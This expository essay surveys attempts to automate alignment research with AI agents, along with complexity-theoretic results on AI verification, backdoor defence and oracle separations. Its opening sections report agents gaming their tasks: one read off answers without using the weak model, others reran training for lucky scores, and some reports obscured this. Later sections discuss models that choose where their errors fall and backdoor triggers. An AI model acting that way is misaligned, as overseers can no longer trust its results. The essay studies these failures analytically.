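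Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and recovered 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. The agents' best method, found on chat data, recovered 0.94 on mathematics but only 0.47 on coding. When the researchers tried one of the agents' leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's production systems, they found no clear improvement. The agents also looked for ways around the task. On one coding test, an agent realized it could run the programs and read off the right answers without using the weak model.

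Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) acknowledges that the company chose a problem "unusually well-suited to automation", because it has a single objective score. The hope is that a general method for learning from weak supervision could train agents to judge research that has no such score. That would reduce hard-to-check problems to easy-to-check ones, but only if the method generalizes, and the results on coding and at production scale are weak evidence that it does.

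Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), had AI agents try to fix ten known faults in AI models, including deception and flattery. The agents trained small models for about 30 minutes at a time and tried to improve the models' scores on public tests. Models trained with the agents' best methods also outscored the untrained models on tests the agents had never seen. Human researchers submitted ideas for seven of the faults, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven. The comparison favoured the agents, because they could keep revising their methods and their result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, while the humans couldn't revise their ideas. Another version of the paper has a more careful title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026).

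In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5 raised the model's audit score to 65 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. This is direct evidence that an AI can help align a stronger one, at least for faults that an audit can find. But the early version had already received some alignment training. People had also chosen the faults and the audit, so the trial doesn't show whether Sonnet 5 could have discovered a fault that nobody had thought to test for.

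Agents have done worse at open-ended research. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had written the original papers scored the results 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, based on small experiments. AI reviewers pointed out many of the problems the human experts later raised, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. The sample is tiny, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers they were scoring, though a repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar result.

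*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye 2026, Epoch AI) tested whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had never seen. Each model had 3,000 hours of GPU time. After an adjustment for training speed, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their reports obscured this. Newer models that had probably seen the human method in training did better but still fell short of it.

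### Why cheap checking matters

In the same autumn, AI systems produced proofs of famous conjectures, including the Riemann hypothesis, and the proof checker Lean made even very long proofs quick to check. Bowkis and colleagues call tasks like proving a theorem crisp because they have clear criteria for success. They call tasks without such criteria fuzzy, such as deciding what an experiment implies about a future AI.

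A numerical score alone doesn't make research easy to check. Epoch AI's task had one, but each attempt was expensive and the scores were noisy, so a useless method could look good after enough tries. A sound proof checker doesn't have this problem, because it rejects a faulty proof however often it is resubmitted. In their own study, Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those the agent had exploited noise in the scores by rerunning the same model in the hope of a luckier result.

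Checking may not explain the whole gap, because mathematics differs from AI research in other ways too. But it does explain why success in mathematics transfers poorly to the assessments the chain depends on, since Lean cannot verify that a formal statement captures what people mean by a safe AI.

Leike admits that his team made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks in 2025, though it focused on them for much of the year. He suggests working around the problem by having agents try many ideas, filter the results and repeat the most interesting experiments. Repetition would expose lucky results, but agents that share a blind spot would repeat the same mistake.

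### Whether the plan is circular

Critics object that determining whether the delegate can be trusted is itself the core of alignment. People can rely on Agent 0's research only if they know that Agent 0 isn't deceiving them, and a general method for knowing this would be much of what they wanted Agent 0 to find. Under Mount's rule, a reduction cannot assume a solution to the problem it is meant to solve.

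Leike replies that aligning a human-level researcher is much easier than aligning a superintelligence, since alignment researchers can read and understand work in their own field. Complexity theorists do accept reductions from a problem to smaller instances of itself. A formula with n variables is satisfiable if it can be satisfied with a variable x set to true or with x set to false, and each case leaves a formula with n − 1 variables. This isn't circular, because the variables eventually run out and the remaining formulas are easy to evaluate, but it can be very slow, since there may be 2ⁿ of them.

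So starting with an alignment problem doesn't by itself make the plan circular. The plan needs a starting case that people can solve directly, and the first agent must also be capable enough to do useful research. Meeting one requirement makes the other harder to meet. The human experts in Kirgis and colleagues' study easily recognized bad papers, which supports Leike. But they had spent months on the same questions, and the papers were plainly weak. A wrong paper that looked excellent would be harder to recognize.

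Bowkis and colleagues expect such papers even from agents that aren't scheming, because training an agent to win human approval removes only the mistakes people notice. Existing ways to help human judges, such as debate between two AIs, don't yet include a good method for combining many uncertain results that depend on one another. A reader commenting on Leike's essay adds that human science corrects itself partly because different groups make different mistakes, whereas copies of one model may all make the same ones. The reader also argues that even routine coding involves many small judgements, such as which results to plot, so people can't separate out the fuzzy parts and check only those.

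In *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025), Carlsmith proposes automating experimental research first, because it is easier to check, and using large amounts of it to learn how to automate conceptual research safely. The experiments could make the later steps safer, but they might not reveal the errors that matter. In *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, he also considers the possibility that humans can't solve the problem themselves and can't automate the work either.

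The plan has already changed what some researchers work on. Wen and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is now designing evaluations that agents can optimize without gaming them. A reply to *A minimal viable product for alignment*, Leike's original proposal, argues that getting good alignment research out of early AI systems is about as important as doing the research directly. The reply still favours doing a good deal of alignment work by hand, partly because people who want to automate a task learn a lot from doing it themselves.

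## Worst-case and average-case hardness

Anyone who hands alignment research to an AI has to check that AI first. Several theorists have tried to prove that such checking, or alignment as a whole, is hard in the technical sense. They take a problem known to be hard and reduce it to a problem about AI. How much we learn from such a proof depends on how it defines the problem about AI and which instances it shows to be hard.

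### Three theorems about verification

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) models an AI system as a function from inputs to outputs, some of which are unsafe. Yao proves that deciding whether a given system is safe on every input is coNP-complete. In coNP, the counterpart of NP, every "no" answer has a short proof that an efficient algorithm can check. Here that proof is a single input on which the system produces an unsafe output.

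The reduction starts from tautology, the problem of deciding whether a formula is true for every choice of values. Given a formula with m variables, Yao builds a system that reads m bits as truth values and acts safely if they make the formula true and harmfully if they make it false. The system is safe on all inputs exactly when the formula is a tautology. A fast safety checker would therefore quickly recognize tautologies and also solve satisfiability, because a formula is unsatisfiable exactly when its negation is a tautology.

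Yao adds that the problem stays hard if the checker may tolerate a small share of unsafe inputs. But the proof covers only shares below 2^(−m), and a single unsafe input out of 2^m already exceeds that, so the checker can't tolerate any. Yao also writes that a tolerance of one in a billion, which society might demand of a powerful AI, falls in the hard region for any sufficiently complex system. But greater complexity moves that tolerance outside the range the proof covers. With 20 input bits there are about a million inputs, so one in a billion does mean zero errors, but a computer can try them all. With 1,000 input bits, one in a billion allows about 10^292 unsafe inputs, and the theorem no longer applies. A tester could run the system on five billion random inputs. If more than one input in a billion were unsafe, the chance of the tests missing all of them would be less than 1 per cent.

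Yao anticipates the objection that worst cases are rare, and replies that a capable AI with bad goals would search for its own edge cases. That is a good reason to worry about rare inputs to one system, and random testing does not address this worry. But the hardness theorem is about a different worst case, the system that is hardest to check. Developers need to check only the systems they have built, and they can try to build ones that are easy to check.

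In *NP-Hard Lower Bound Complexity for Semantic Self-Verification*, Young (2026) asks whether an AI can verify that it has understood its own rules. In the model, the rules contain ambiguous terms, each with two possible meanings, and constraints that exclude some combinations of meanings. The problem is to decide whether some choice of meanings satisfies every constraint. Young proves that this is NP-complete by reducing 3SAT to it. The reduction is little more than relabelling, since each variable becomes a term, true and false become its two meanings, and each clause becomes a constraint.

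Young's example has three principles. "Helpful" can mean giving users what they request or serving their best interests, "honest" can mean avoiding falsehoods or correcting misconceptions, and "privacy" can mean not sharing data or not recording conversations. The example adds two constraints: an AI that gives users what they request has to record the conversation, and an AI that corrects misconceptions has to serve users' best interests. Five of the eight combinations satisfy both. Young points out that n terms allow 2ⁿ combinations, but each constraint in the example links only two terms. A well-known algorithm quickly handles any number of such constraints. The problem becomes NP-complete only when constraints link three or more terms.

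Young grants that the bound concerns the worst case, but still suggests that an AI that answers quickly cannot have verified its interpretation completely. The AI might have done so, because its particular rules may be easy to check. The rules also stay the same across conversations, so a developer could check them once in advance. Even a consistent interpretation may be wrong, because the AI could settle on meanings that satisfy every constraint but that nobody intended.

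*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) considers arbitrary programs and reaches the stronger conclusion that no algorithm can verify them all, however long it runs. The argument starts from the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it ever stops. Rice's theorem (1953) extends this result to every property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack.

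Suppose a program that runs forever and does nothing counts as safe. To find out whether some program M halts, we write a new program that runs M and then does something harmful if M halts. The new program is unsafe exactly when M halts, so a perfect safety checker would solve the halting problem.

Finite hardware partly avoids this problem, because a verifier could in principle check every state of one fixed machine, though in the worst case this would take far too long. But a 1950 theorem of Boris Trakhtenbrot implies that no algorithm can decide in general whether a property holds on finite machines of every size. Gumbau Mezquita also uses Rice's theorem to show that no algorithm can always tell whether a safe program that rewrites itself will remain safe after its next change.

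Gumbau Mezquita concludes from this that we can certify a system's lasting safety only if its behaviour has stopped changing. But the theorem only rules out a single algorithm that works for all self-modifying programs, not a proof about a particular one. For example, a program that prints the number 1 and rewrites itself every day to print the next number up never stops changing its behaviour, yet it is easy to prove that it will never print a negative number.

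The hard instances in all three proofs are logic puzzles or halting questions built into an imaginary AI system. Real systems might be as hard to check, because nobody has a good theory of what trained networks compute, but these theorems are not evidence either way.

### A bound on communication

*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) proves a lower bound on how much agents must communicate to reach agreement, however fast or clever they are. In its model, N agents, some human and some AI, exchange messages about M objectives. For every objective, any two agents must end up with estimates within ε of each other, with probability above 1 − δ. In the worst case, this requires at least on the order of M × N² × log(1/ε) bits of communication.

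The proof appears in a longer version, *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025). Each agent holds a private number, and the objective is the sum of all the numbers, suitably scaled. If one agent reveals too little about its number, a second agent can't estimate the sum precisely enough for the two to agree. Each pair therefore needs about log(1/ε) bits, and Nayebi adds up these bits over all pairs of agents and all objectives.

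Adding up the bits for every pair counts the same information many times. Suppose 100 agents must agree to within 1/1,000. There are 4,950 pairs, which at about 9 bits each would need some 45,000 bits. But 99 of the agents could send their numbers to the remaining one, who adds everything up and sends each of them the total. At 17 bits per message, which is plenty, this takes fewer than 3,400 bits. So the argument supports a number of bits that grows in proportion to the number of agents, but not to its square. The growth in proportion to M does hold if the objectives are unrelated, as in the proof.

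The bound is also small for moderate numbers of objectives and agents. Even with the square, 1,000 objectives and 100 agents at the same precision would need about 100 million bits, or 12.5 megabytes, about the size of a few photographs. The number of bits becomes prohibitive only when M is astronomically large, such as if people needed a separate agreement for every possible state of the world. Nayebi also gives stronger bounds for narrower kinds of protocol. Some of these grow with the number of states that an objective can depend on, which may be exponential in the length of a state's description.

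Nayebi concludes that people should agree on a short list of values and concentrate oversight on the situations where errors would do the most damage. He has applied this advice in his work on corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off, which he breaks down into a few objectives in a strict order of priority. Of the four results, only his has led its author to a particular subproblem. Although the theorem supports keeping the list short, it gives no reason to include corrigibility.

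The verification theorems, like most NP-completeness proofs, are a reason to look for special cases, which here are kinds of AI system designed to be easy to check. Researchers wanted such systems before anyone proved these theorems, and the proofs don't show which restrictions would keep a system both checkable and useful.

### Hard somewhere, easy almost everywhere

A problem is hard in the worst case if every efficient algorithm fails on some instances, but these may be so rare that nobody ever encounters one. In a random 3SAT formula with 100 variables and 1,000 clauses, any given assignment of values satisfies each clause with probability 7/8, so it satisfies all 1,000 with probability (7/8)^1000. There are 2^100 possible assignments, so the chance that at least one works is less than 1 in 10^27. A program that answers "unsatisfiable" without reading the formula would be right almost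 every time. With only 200 clauses, most formulas are satisfiable and simple methods usually find a solution. Whether a problem is hard on average therefore depends on where its instances come from.

In 1995 Impagliazzo described five worlds we might live in, depending on what kinds of hard problems exist. He illustrated them with a teacher who wants to embarrass the young Carl Friedrich Gauss by setting problems Gauss can't solve. The teacher must be able to show the class a solution that everyone can check.

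| World | What is true in it | What the teacher can do |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | Every problem in NP has an efficient algorithm | Nothing, because Gauss can solve any problem whose solution the class can check |
| Heuristica | NP has hard instances, but they are hard to find | Find a hard problem, but only by working about as long as Gauss needs to solve it |
| Pessiland | Hard instances are easy to generate, but there are no one-way functions | Set problems that defeat Gauss, but without knowing the solutions |
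| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist, but public-key encryption does not | Set a hard problem and keep the solution ready |
| Cryptomania | Public-key encryption exists | Exchange secrets with the other pupils while Gauss listens |

If we live in Heuristica, theorems like Yao's and Young's are true and no efficient algorithm can verify every system, but an efficient checker could still handle nearly every system that anyone is likely to produce. So even a proof that P ≠ NP would not let us use these theorems to make predictions about real AI systems.

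Most cryptographers believe that we live in Cryptomania, but nobody has proved it. A proof that one-way functions exist would also prove that P ≠ NP. The results of autumn 2026 don't exclude any of the five worlds. OpenAI refuted the exponential-time hypothesis, but one-way functions require a weaker assumption, since they only have to take more than polynomial time to invert. The proof that VP ≠ VNP doesn't settle which world we live in either, because a codebreaker isn't limited to adding and multiplying.

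### When random instances are as hard as any

For some problems, the difficulty can't be confined to rare instances. The best-known example is the permanent, which is as hard to compute as counting the solutions of any problem in NP. Richard Lipton pointed out in 1991 that a program that correctly computes most permanents modulo a prime can be used to compute all of them.

Suppose a program gives the right permanent for all but 1/12 of the 3×3 matrices modulo 11, where only the remainder after division by 11 matters. We want the permanent of a particular matrix A, which may be one that the program gets wrong.

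1. We pick a matrix B at random, with each entry between 0 and 10.
2. We ask the program for the permanents of A + B, A + 2B, A + 3B and A + 4B.
3. If the answers are q₁, q₂, q₃ and q₄, we compute 4q₁ − 6q₂ + 4q₃ − q₄ modulo 11.

The result is the permanent of A if all four answers are right. Each entry of A + tB has the form a + tb, and the permanent is a sum of products of three entries, so the permanent of A + tB is a polynomial in t of degree at most 3. Its value at t = 0 is the permanent of A. Four points determine such a polynomial, and the formula in step 3 computes its value at 0.

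For example, if every entry of a 3 × 3 matrix A is 1, its permanent is 6. Suppose the random matrix B has rows (2, 7, 1), (8, 2, 8) and (1, 8, 2). The permanents of A + tB for t = 1, 2, 3 and 4 leave remainders of 1, 1, 4 and 8 when divided by 11. Interpolating from these remainders to t = 0 gives 4 × 1 − 6 × 1 + 4 × 4 − 8 = 6, which is the permanent of A.

Adding a random number modulo 11 makes every remainder equally likely, so each of the four matrices in step 2, taken by itself, is completely random whatever A is. The program is wrong on each with probability at most 1/12, so it is wrong on at least one of the four with probability at most 4/12. The method therefore succeeds at least two times in three. If we repeat it 100 times with a new B each time and take the most frequent result, that result is wrong less than once in 250.

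For an n×n matrix, the same argument needs n + 1 evaluations and a prime larger than n + 1, and it works if the program is wrong on at most 1/(3(n + 1)) of matrices. So if no efficient program computes every permanent modulo such a prime, every efficient program fails on more than that share of random matrices. Later researchers found ways to recover the correct permanent from programs that are wrong far more often.

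The reduction for the permanent goes from the hardest instances of the problem to random instances of the same problem, and it relies on the permanent being a polynomial. Nobody knows how to do the same for satisfiability, since a random change to a formula can create or destroy solutions unpredictably, so the answer for the changed formula is little help in solving the original.

### Lattices, and a limit on the method

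Cryptographers want problems that are hard on random instances, because they have to generate keys at random. Lattices supply some of the best candidates. A lattice is a regular grid of points formed by adding whole-number multiples of basis vectors. Finding a closest pair of points in the grid is easy in two dimensions but seems to be very hard in hundreds.

In 1996 Miklós Ajtai proved that anyone who could solve random instances of one lattice problem could approximate the shortest distance between points in any lattice. In the random problem, the solver receives random vectors modulo some number q and must find a combination of them, with small whole-number coefficients, that adds to zero. Ajtai's theorem gave cryptographers one-way functions that are secure as long as a lattice problem is hard in the worst case.

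In learning with errors, a problem Oded Regev introduced in 2005, the task is to recover a secret list of numbers from equations that are slightly wrong. If the secret is x = 3 and y = 5, one equation modulo 97 might be 10x + 4y = 51, although the true value is 50. If the equations were exact, school algebra would reveal the secret. But each step of the algebra combines equations and their errors, until the errors swamp the answer. Regev showed that a method for solving random instances would yield a quantum algorithm for approximating lattice problems in the worst case, and he built a public-key encryption scheme on the problem. So if those lattice problems are hard for quantum computers, secure public-key encryption exists and we live in Cryptomania.

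The United States adopted encryption standards based on related lattice problems in 2024. As of December 2026, no one has found an efficient attack on learning with errors or proved that it is hard. Even a proof that P ≠ NP would not be enough to show that it is hard, because the approximate problems in these theorems are probably not NP-complete. At that level of approximation, both "yes" and "no" answers have short proofs, which theorists don't expect of any NP-complete problem.

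Andrej Bogdanov and Luca Trevisan found evidence in 2003 that this gap is hard to close. They considered reductions in which all the questions are chosen in advance, as in the method for the permanent. If such a reduction connected the worst case of an NP-complete problem to the average case of any problem in NP, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its third level. The polynomial hierarchy is an infinite sequence of complexity classes that starts with P and NP, and most theorists believe all its levels are different.

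The argument turns the reduction into a way to convince a sceptic that a formula has no solution. The sceptic runs the reduction and passes its random questions to a prover. The prover must support each "yes" with a short proof, so it can cheat only by answering "no" when the truth is "yes". But the sceptic has a hint prepared in advance, the share of random questions whose true answer is "yes", and will notice if too many "yes" answers are missing. Every unsatisfiable formula would then have a short interactive proof of this kind, which would make the hierarchy collapse.

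The permanent doesn't contradict the theorem, because computing it is a counting problem and probably lies outside NP. The theorem also doesn't rule out reductions that choose later questions based on earlier answers. But a researcher who proves that some alignment task is NP-complete can't expect a standard argument to show that typical cases are hard too.

### Rare errors and chosen errors

Alignment researchers draw a related distinction when they ask how reliable an AI has to be. Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on alignment theory, calls a situation low-stakes if no single decision matters much. People then have time to notice mistakes and retrain the system before the harm adds up, so good average performance is enough. In a high-stakes situation, one bad decision can do irreversible damage. Christiano used the distinction in 2021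 to divide the work, so that in the low-stakes case he could look for a good training objective without also having to ensure that the system never fails badly.

Yao calculates that an AI making 1,000 decisions a second and failing once in a billion would fail about every 11.6 days. Those 31 or so mistakes a year would hardly matter for an AI that sorts email, but they would be far too many for one that could start a war.

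Where an AI's errors fall matters as well as how often they occur. The alignment team of the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) hopes to prove that certain training methods, given enough data and computation, produce an AI that is honest with probability 1 − ε. In its 2025 research agenda, the team notes that standard learning theory treats the failures as randomly scattered, but that a sufficiently advanced model might control where they fall.

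Suppose an AI handles a million requests, ten of which are critical, and gets 100 wrong. If the errors fall at random, the chance that they include at least one critical request is about 0.1 per cent. If the model chooses which requests to get wrong, it can fail all ten critical ones. The average error rate is one in 10,000 in both cases, so someone who looked only at that rate would see no difference.

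The method for the permanent works even if an adversary chooses in advance which 1/12 of matrices the program gets wrong. The adversary can't target the computation for A, because each matrix the program receives is random. The user must send the four matrices to separate copies that can't communicate, since A + B and A + 2B together reveal A. If people could disguise critical requests in the same way, a small error rate would again be safe. But most requests lack the algebraic structure this requires. For example, nobody can work out whether a reactor design is safe by combining an AI's answers to four random questions.

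UK AISI suggests averaging over many outputs so that people never rely on a single response. This would help against scattered errors, but it wouldn't remove an error that the model made every time. The team lists high-stakes deployment among the problems that still need a robust solution.

### Defence against a random trigger

A backdoor is a hidden change that makes a system misbehave on a particular input, called the trigger. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study when a defender can recognize the trigger as it arrives. They describe a game with four steps:

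1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a function f from some agreed class.
2. Chance picks the trigger from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function from the same class. It must differ from f on the trigger, and on at most a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f and a random input, or the backdoored function and the trigger, and must tell which.

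The attacker knows the defender's method, and the defender can read the full description of the function.

The random trigger is essential. Suppose the class consists of functions that return "yes" on exactly one input. An attacker who could choose the trigger would pick it first, then choose an f that returns "yes" on it and a backdoored function that returns "yes" on some other input. Whether or not the function was backdoored, the defender would almost always see a function with one special input and a different input that looks ordinary, so no method could do better than guessing.

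If the trigger is chosen at random after the attacker has chosen f, it is almost certainly not f's special input. The backdoored function must then return "yes" on the trigger, which becomes its special input. The defender only has to check whether the function they receive returns "yes" on the input that comes with it.

Christiano and colleagues show that the success of a defender with unlimited time depends almost entirely on the class's VC dimension, a standard measure of its flexibility. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs on which the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. The class in the example has VC dimension 1, because none of its functions answers "yes" on two inputs. The defender almost always wins if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension.

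The defender tests the function on random inputs and uses the results to predict how a normal function in the class would answer on the suspicious input. A small sample rarely includes any of the inputs on which the attacker changed the function's answer. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and flags the suspicious input if most of the predictions disagree with the function's actual answer. With a VC dimension of 10 and an ε of 1 in 100,000, samples of about 20,000 inputs let the defender win more than 99.8 per cent of the time.

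This method reduces defence to learning. If an efficient algorithm can learn the functions in a class from examples, an efficient defender exists. The converse is false, at least for functions that can consult a shared table of random answers. Christiano and colleagues describe a class of such functions that no efficient algorithm can learn but that a defender can protect.

If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) exist, no efficient defender can protect the class of all polynomial-size circuits. The proof uses the same tools as Sahai and Waters's encryption scheme. The attacker's f is an obfuscated program that computes that scheme's keyed function, F_k. The backdoored version contains a reduced key that can't compute F_k at the trigger, and a wrong answer is hard-coded for that input. If the attacker had hard-coded the right answer, the program would behave exactly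 like f, and iO would hide the change. Since the reduced key gives no clue to the right answer, an efficient defender can't tell whether the hard-coded answer is right or wrong.

Some simpler programs allow a defence that needs no learning. A decision tree checks one bit of the input at a time and branches left or right until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. If the inputs are uniformly random, a leaf 20 steps down receives about one input in a million. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, fewer than 0.1 per cent of inputs reach leaves 20 or more steps down.

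Suppose that a backdoored tree may differ from the original on at most one input in 2⁴⁰. The two trees disagree on every input that follows the same path as the trigger in both, and the number of bits those two paths test is at most the sum of their lengths. The lengths must therefore add up to at least 40, so at least one path has 20 steps or more. The path in the original tree is very unlikely to be that long, because the trigger was chosen at random after the attacker had fixed that tree. The defender can therefore flag any input that reaches a leaf at least 20 steps down, which takes a single run of the tree.

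An AI that was waiting for a good moment to misbehave would be more like an attacker who chooses the trigger, so a defence that assumes a random trigger might not stop it. But whether a chosen input defeats the defender depends on the other rules of the game. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) lets the attacker choose specific inputs but not the distribution, and shows that a defence still exists for all tasks with bounded VC dimension. In Christiano and colleagues' game, the attacker controls the distribution but not the trigger, so neither game is a harder version of the other.

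*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) describes ways to remove a backdoor without first detecting it. According to Christiano and colleagues, one of these methods recovers good answers for functions that are close to polynomials, which is also the property that made the permanent easy to correct. For some distributions of inputs, removing a backdoor this way is no easier than learning a clean function from scratch, so the work concentrates on well-behaved distributions.

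*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) shows that when an attacker can only tamper with training data, a defender with enough labelled examples can learn to recognize the triggers. This result assumes, among other things, that the rule behind the triggers belongs to a class of limited VC dimension. It may be little help against an AI that developed its own trigger, since people would have few examples of it to label.

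*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch et al., 2025) shows that cryptographic assumptions also imply limits on how well filters outside a model can block harmful prompts and outputs.

Christiano and colleagues conjectured that if one-way functions exist, then there is a class of functions that, without any table of random answers, people can evaluate and defend efficiently but not learn efficiently. UK AISI still listed this conjecture as an open problem in 2025. Christiano and colleagues also asked for a natural example of such a class. One candidate is circuits whose depth grows only logarithmically with input size. Nobody can learn these circuits efficiently if a problem related to RSA is hard, but Christiano and colleagues could not determine whether an efficient defender exists. If one does, people could recognize a hidden trigger in a system even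 when the system's behaviour is too complex to learn from examples.

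## Oracle separations and assuming a subproblem solved

A defender who can read a program's code sometimes catches a backdoor that no amount of experimenting would reveal. Complexity theorists study the limits of experimenting by using oracles, which answer questions but have no code to read. They give every algorithm the same oracle and ask which theorems stay true. Alignment researchers do something similar when they imagine a perfect solution to one subproblem and ask what would still be hard.

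### Two oracles for P versus NP

Most proofs in complexity theory relativize, meaning they stay valid when every machine in them gets the same oracle. The proof that P is contained in NP is an example.

Baker, Gill and Solovay (1975), in *Relativizations of the P =? NP Question*, showed that no such argument can settle P versus NP. They found one oracle that makes the two classes equal and another that makes them different.

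The first oracle can be any PSPACE-complete problem, such as deciding whether a quantified Boolean formula is true. An efficient algorithm with this oracle can solve every problem in PSPACE. Even with the oracle, NP contains no problems outside PSPACE, because a machine with polynomial memory can run the checker on each possible proof in turn, reusing the same memory, and compute the oracle's answers itself. So relative to this oracle, P and NP both equal PSPACE.

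The second oracle holds a set of secret strings of 0s and 1s, and tells anyone who asks whether a given string is in the set. The problem is to decide whether the set contains any string as long as the input. This problem is in NP relative to the oracle, because a secret string is a short proof that a checker can confirm with one query. To make sure that no efficient algorithm solves it, Baker and colleagues go through a list of all such algorithms and do the following for each:

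1. Choose a length n greater than that of any string that has come up so far, and large enough that the algorithm takes fewer than 2ⁿ steps.
2. Run the algorithm on an input of length n, with the set as it stands.
3. If the algorithm answers "yes", leave all strings of length n out of the set. If it answers "no", add one string of length n that it didn't ask about.

The algorithm is wrong in both cases. Step 3 always finds a string the algorithm hasn't asked about, because there are 2ⁿ strings of length n and the algorithm had time to ask about fewer. An algorithm that takes n² steps can ask about at most 400 of the 1,048,576 strings of length 20. Even an algorithm that takes n¹⁰ steps can't ask about every string of length n once n is at least 59. Adding the string doesn't change the algorithm's answer, since the algorithm never asked about it, and later rounds add only longer strings.

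A relativizing proof that P = NP would also work with the second oracle, and a relativizing proof that P ≠ NP would also work with the first, so neither kind of proof can exist. A successful proof can still use many relativizing steps, as long as at least one step doesn't relativize.

The two oracles are not evidence about whether P equals NP. Kurt Mehlhorn showed that by one measure most oracles make P and NP differ, but real computers have no oracle. Fortnow, in *The Role of Relativization in Complexity Theory*, argues against inferring anything about the real world from how random oracles behave. The second proof also depends on how a machine accesses the oracle. Baker and colleagues note that it fails if the machine has to read the oracle's contents from a tape. If the tape gave the status of every string in order, even a checker that already had the secret string could not reach its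 entry in time.

### No shared key from one-way functions alone

Cryptographers use the same method to compare tools. In secret-key agreement, two people who share no secret agree on one while an eavesdropper hears every message they exchange. Public-key encryption makes this possible. By the late 1980s, researchers had repeatedly failed to base secret-key agreement on one-way functions alone. Impagliazzo and Rudich explained why in *Limits on the Provable Consequences of One-way Permutations* (1990).

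They gave everyone an oracle for a random permutation, which shuffles all the strings of a given length. Anyone can ask where a string goes. Finding which string went to a given place requires trying strings until one fits, so the permutation is one-way by the counting argument.

Two people can use such an oracle to agree on a string that is hard for an eavesdropper to find, using a scheme that Ralph Merkle invented in the 1970s. Suppose there are 10¹² strings. Alice looks up a million random strings and publishes the places they go to. Bob tries random strings until one goes to a place on her list, which takes about a million tries, and announces that place. Alice and Bob now both know the string. Eve, the eavesdropper, knows only the place, and she needs 500 billion tries on average to find the string.

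Eve's work is roughly the square of theirs. This gives them a real advantage, but security in the usual sense requires her work to grow faster than any polynomial. Impagliazzo and Rudich proved that, if P = NP, no protocol using this oracle achieves that level of security.

Their argument is easiest to follow without the oracle. If P = NP, Eve can efficiently pick a random run of Alice's program that fits the messages she has overheard. Given those messages, Alice's actual run is just as random from Bob's point of view, so Eve gets Bob's key as often as Alice does. The oracle gives Alice and Bob one further advantage, because both may have asked it about the same string, as in Merkle's scheme. Eve therefore generates many plausible runs and asks the oracle about the strings in them, until she has very probably found every string that both Alice and Bob asked about.

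Anyone who built key agreement from an arbitrary one-way permutation, using the permutation only as a black box, would also prove P ≠ NP. Impagliazzo and Rudich combined a random permutation with an oracle that makes P equal NP. In the resulting world, a version of Minicrypt, people have private-key encryption, digital signatures and pseudorandom generators, but no key agreement or oblivious transfer. Therefore no relativizing argument can show that any of the first three implies key agreement or oblivious transfer.

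### Ways round a separation

An oracle separation shows that a technique can't prove a result, but the result may still be true. In 1986 Fortnow and Michael Sipser built an oracle relative to which some problem in coNP has no interactive proof, and they conjectured that such problems also exist without the oracle. Three years later Fortnow and three colleagues proved that every problem in coNP has an interactive proof, and Shamir soon extended their theorem to IP = PSPACE.

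The oracle separation doesn't rule out the proof of IP = PSPACE because the proof turns a formula into a polynomial, which the verifier evaluates at numbers such as 5 and 7. An oracle that only takes strings of 0s and 1s gives no values for those inputs. Fortnow shows that IP = PSPACE holds relative to oracles extended to supply such values, which supports his view that the proof avoids the oracle barrier because it uses algebra.

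Impagliazzo and Rudich knew of one exception in cryptography. A user picks a random string x and publishes f(x) as her identity, where f is a one-way function. She later proves in zero knowledge that she knows x. To use the 3-colouring protocol, she has to translate the statement "I know a string that f sends to this identity" into a graph, which requires the circuit that computes f. The scheme works with any real one-way function, but it is impossible if f is an oracle, because then there is no circuit.

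Identity-based encryption, a more striking case, lets a sender use the recipient's email address as a public key. A central authority publishes one short master key and gives each user a private key. Boneh, Papakonstantinou and colleagues proved in *On the Impossibility of Basing Identity Based Encryption on Trapdoor Permutations* (2008) that no black-box construction can build such a scheme from ordinary public-key encryption, because the short master key has to represent exponentially many public keys.

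In *How powerful are the DDH hard groups?*, Papakonstantinou, Rackoff and Vahlis ruled out black-box constructions from another common assumption, decisional Diffie-Hellman (DDH). DDH concerns certain groups, which are sets of elements with a form of multiplication. It assumes that someone who sees gᵃ and gᵇ, but not the exponents a and b, cannot efficiently tell g^(ab) from a random element.

In 2017 Nico Döttling and Sanjam Garg built identity-based encryption from a weaker assumption about such groups, that nobody can efficiently compute g^(ab). Anyone who could compute it could also recognize it, so DDH is enough too. Their scheme uses a tree with a leaf for every possible address and an ordinary public key at each leaf. Each branching point has a short fingerprint of the two points below it, and the master key contains the fingerprint at the top. The whole tree is too large to write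 down, but the authority can compute any single path through it.

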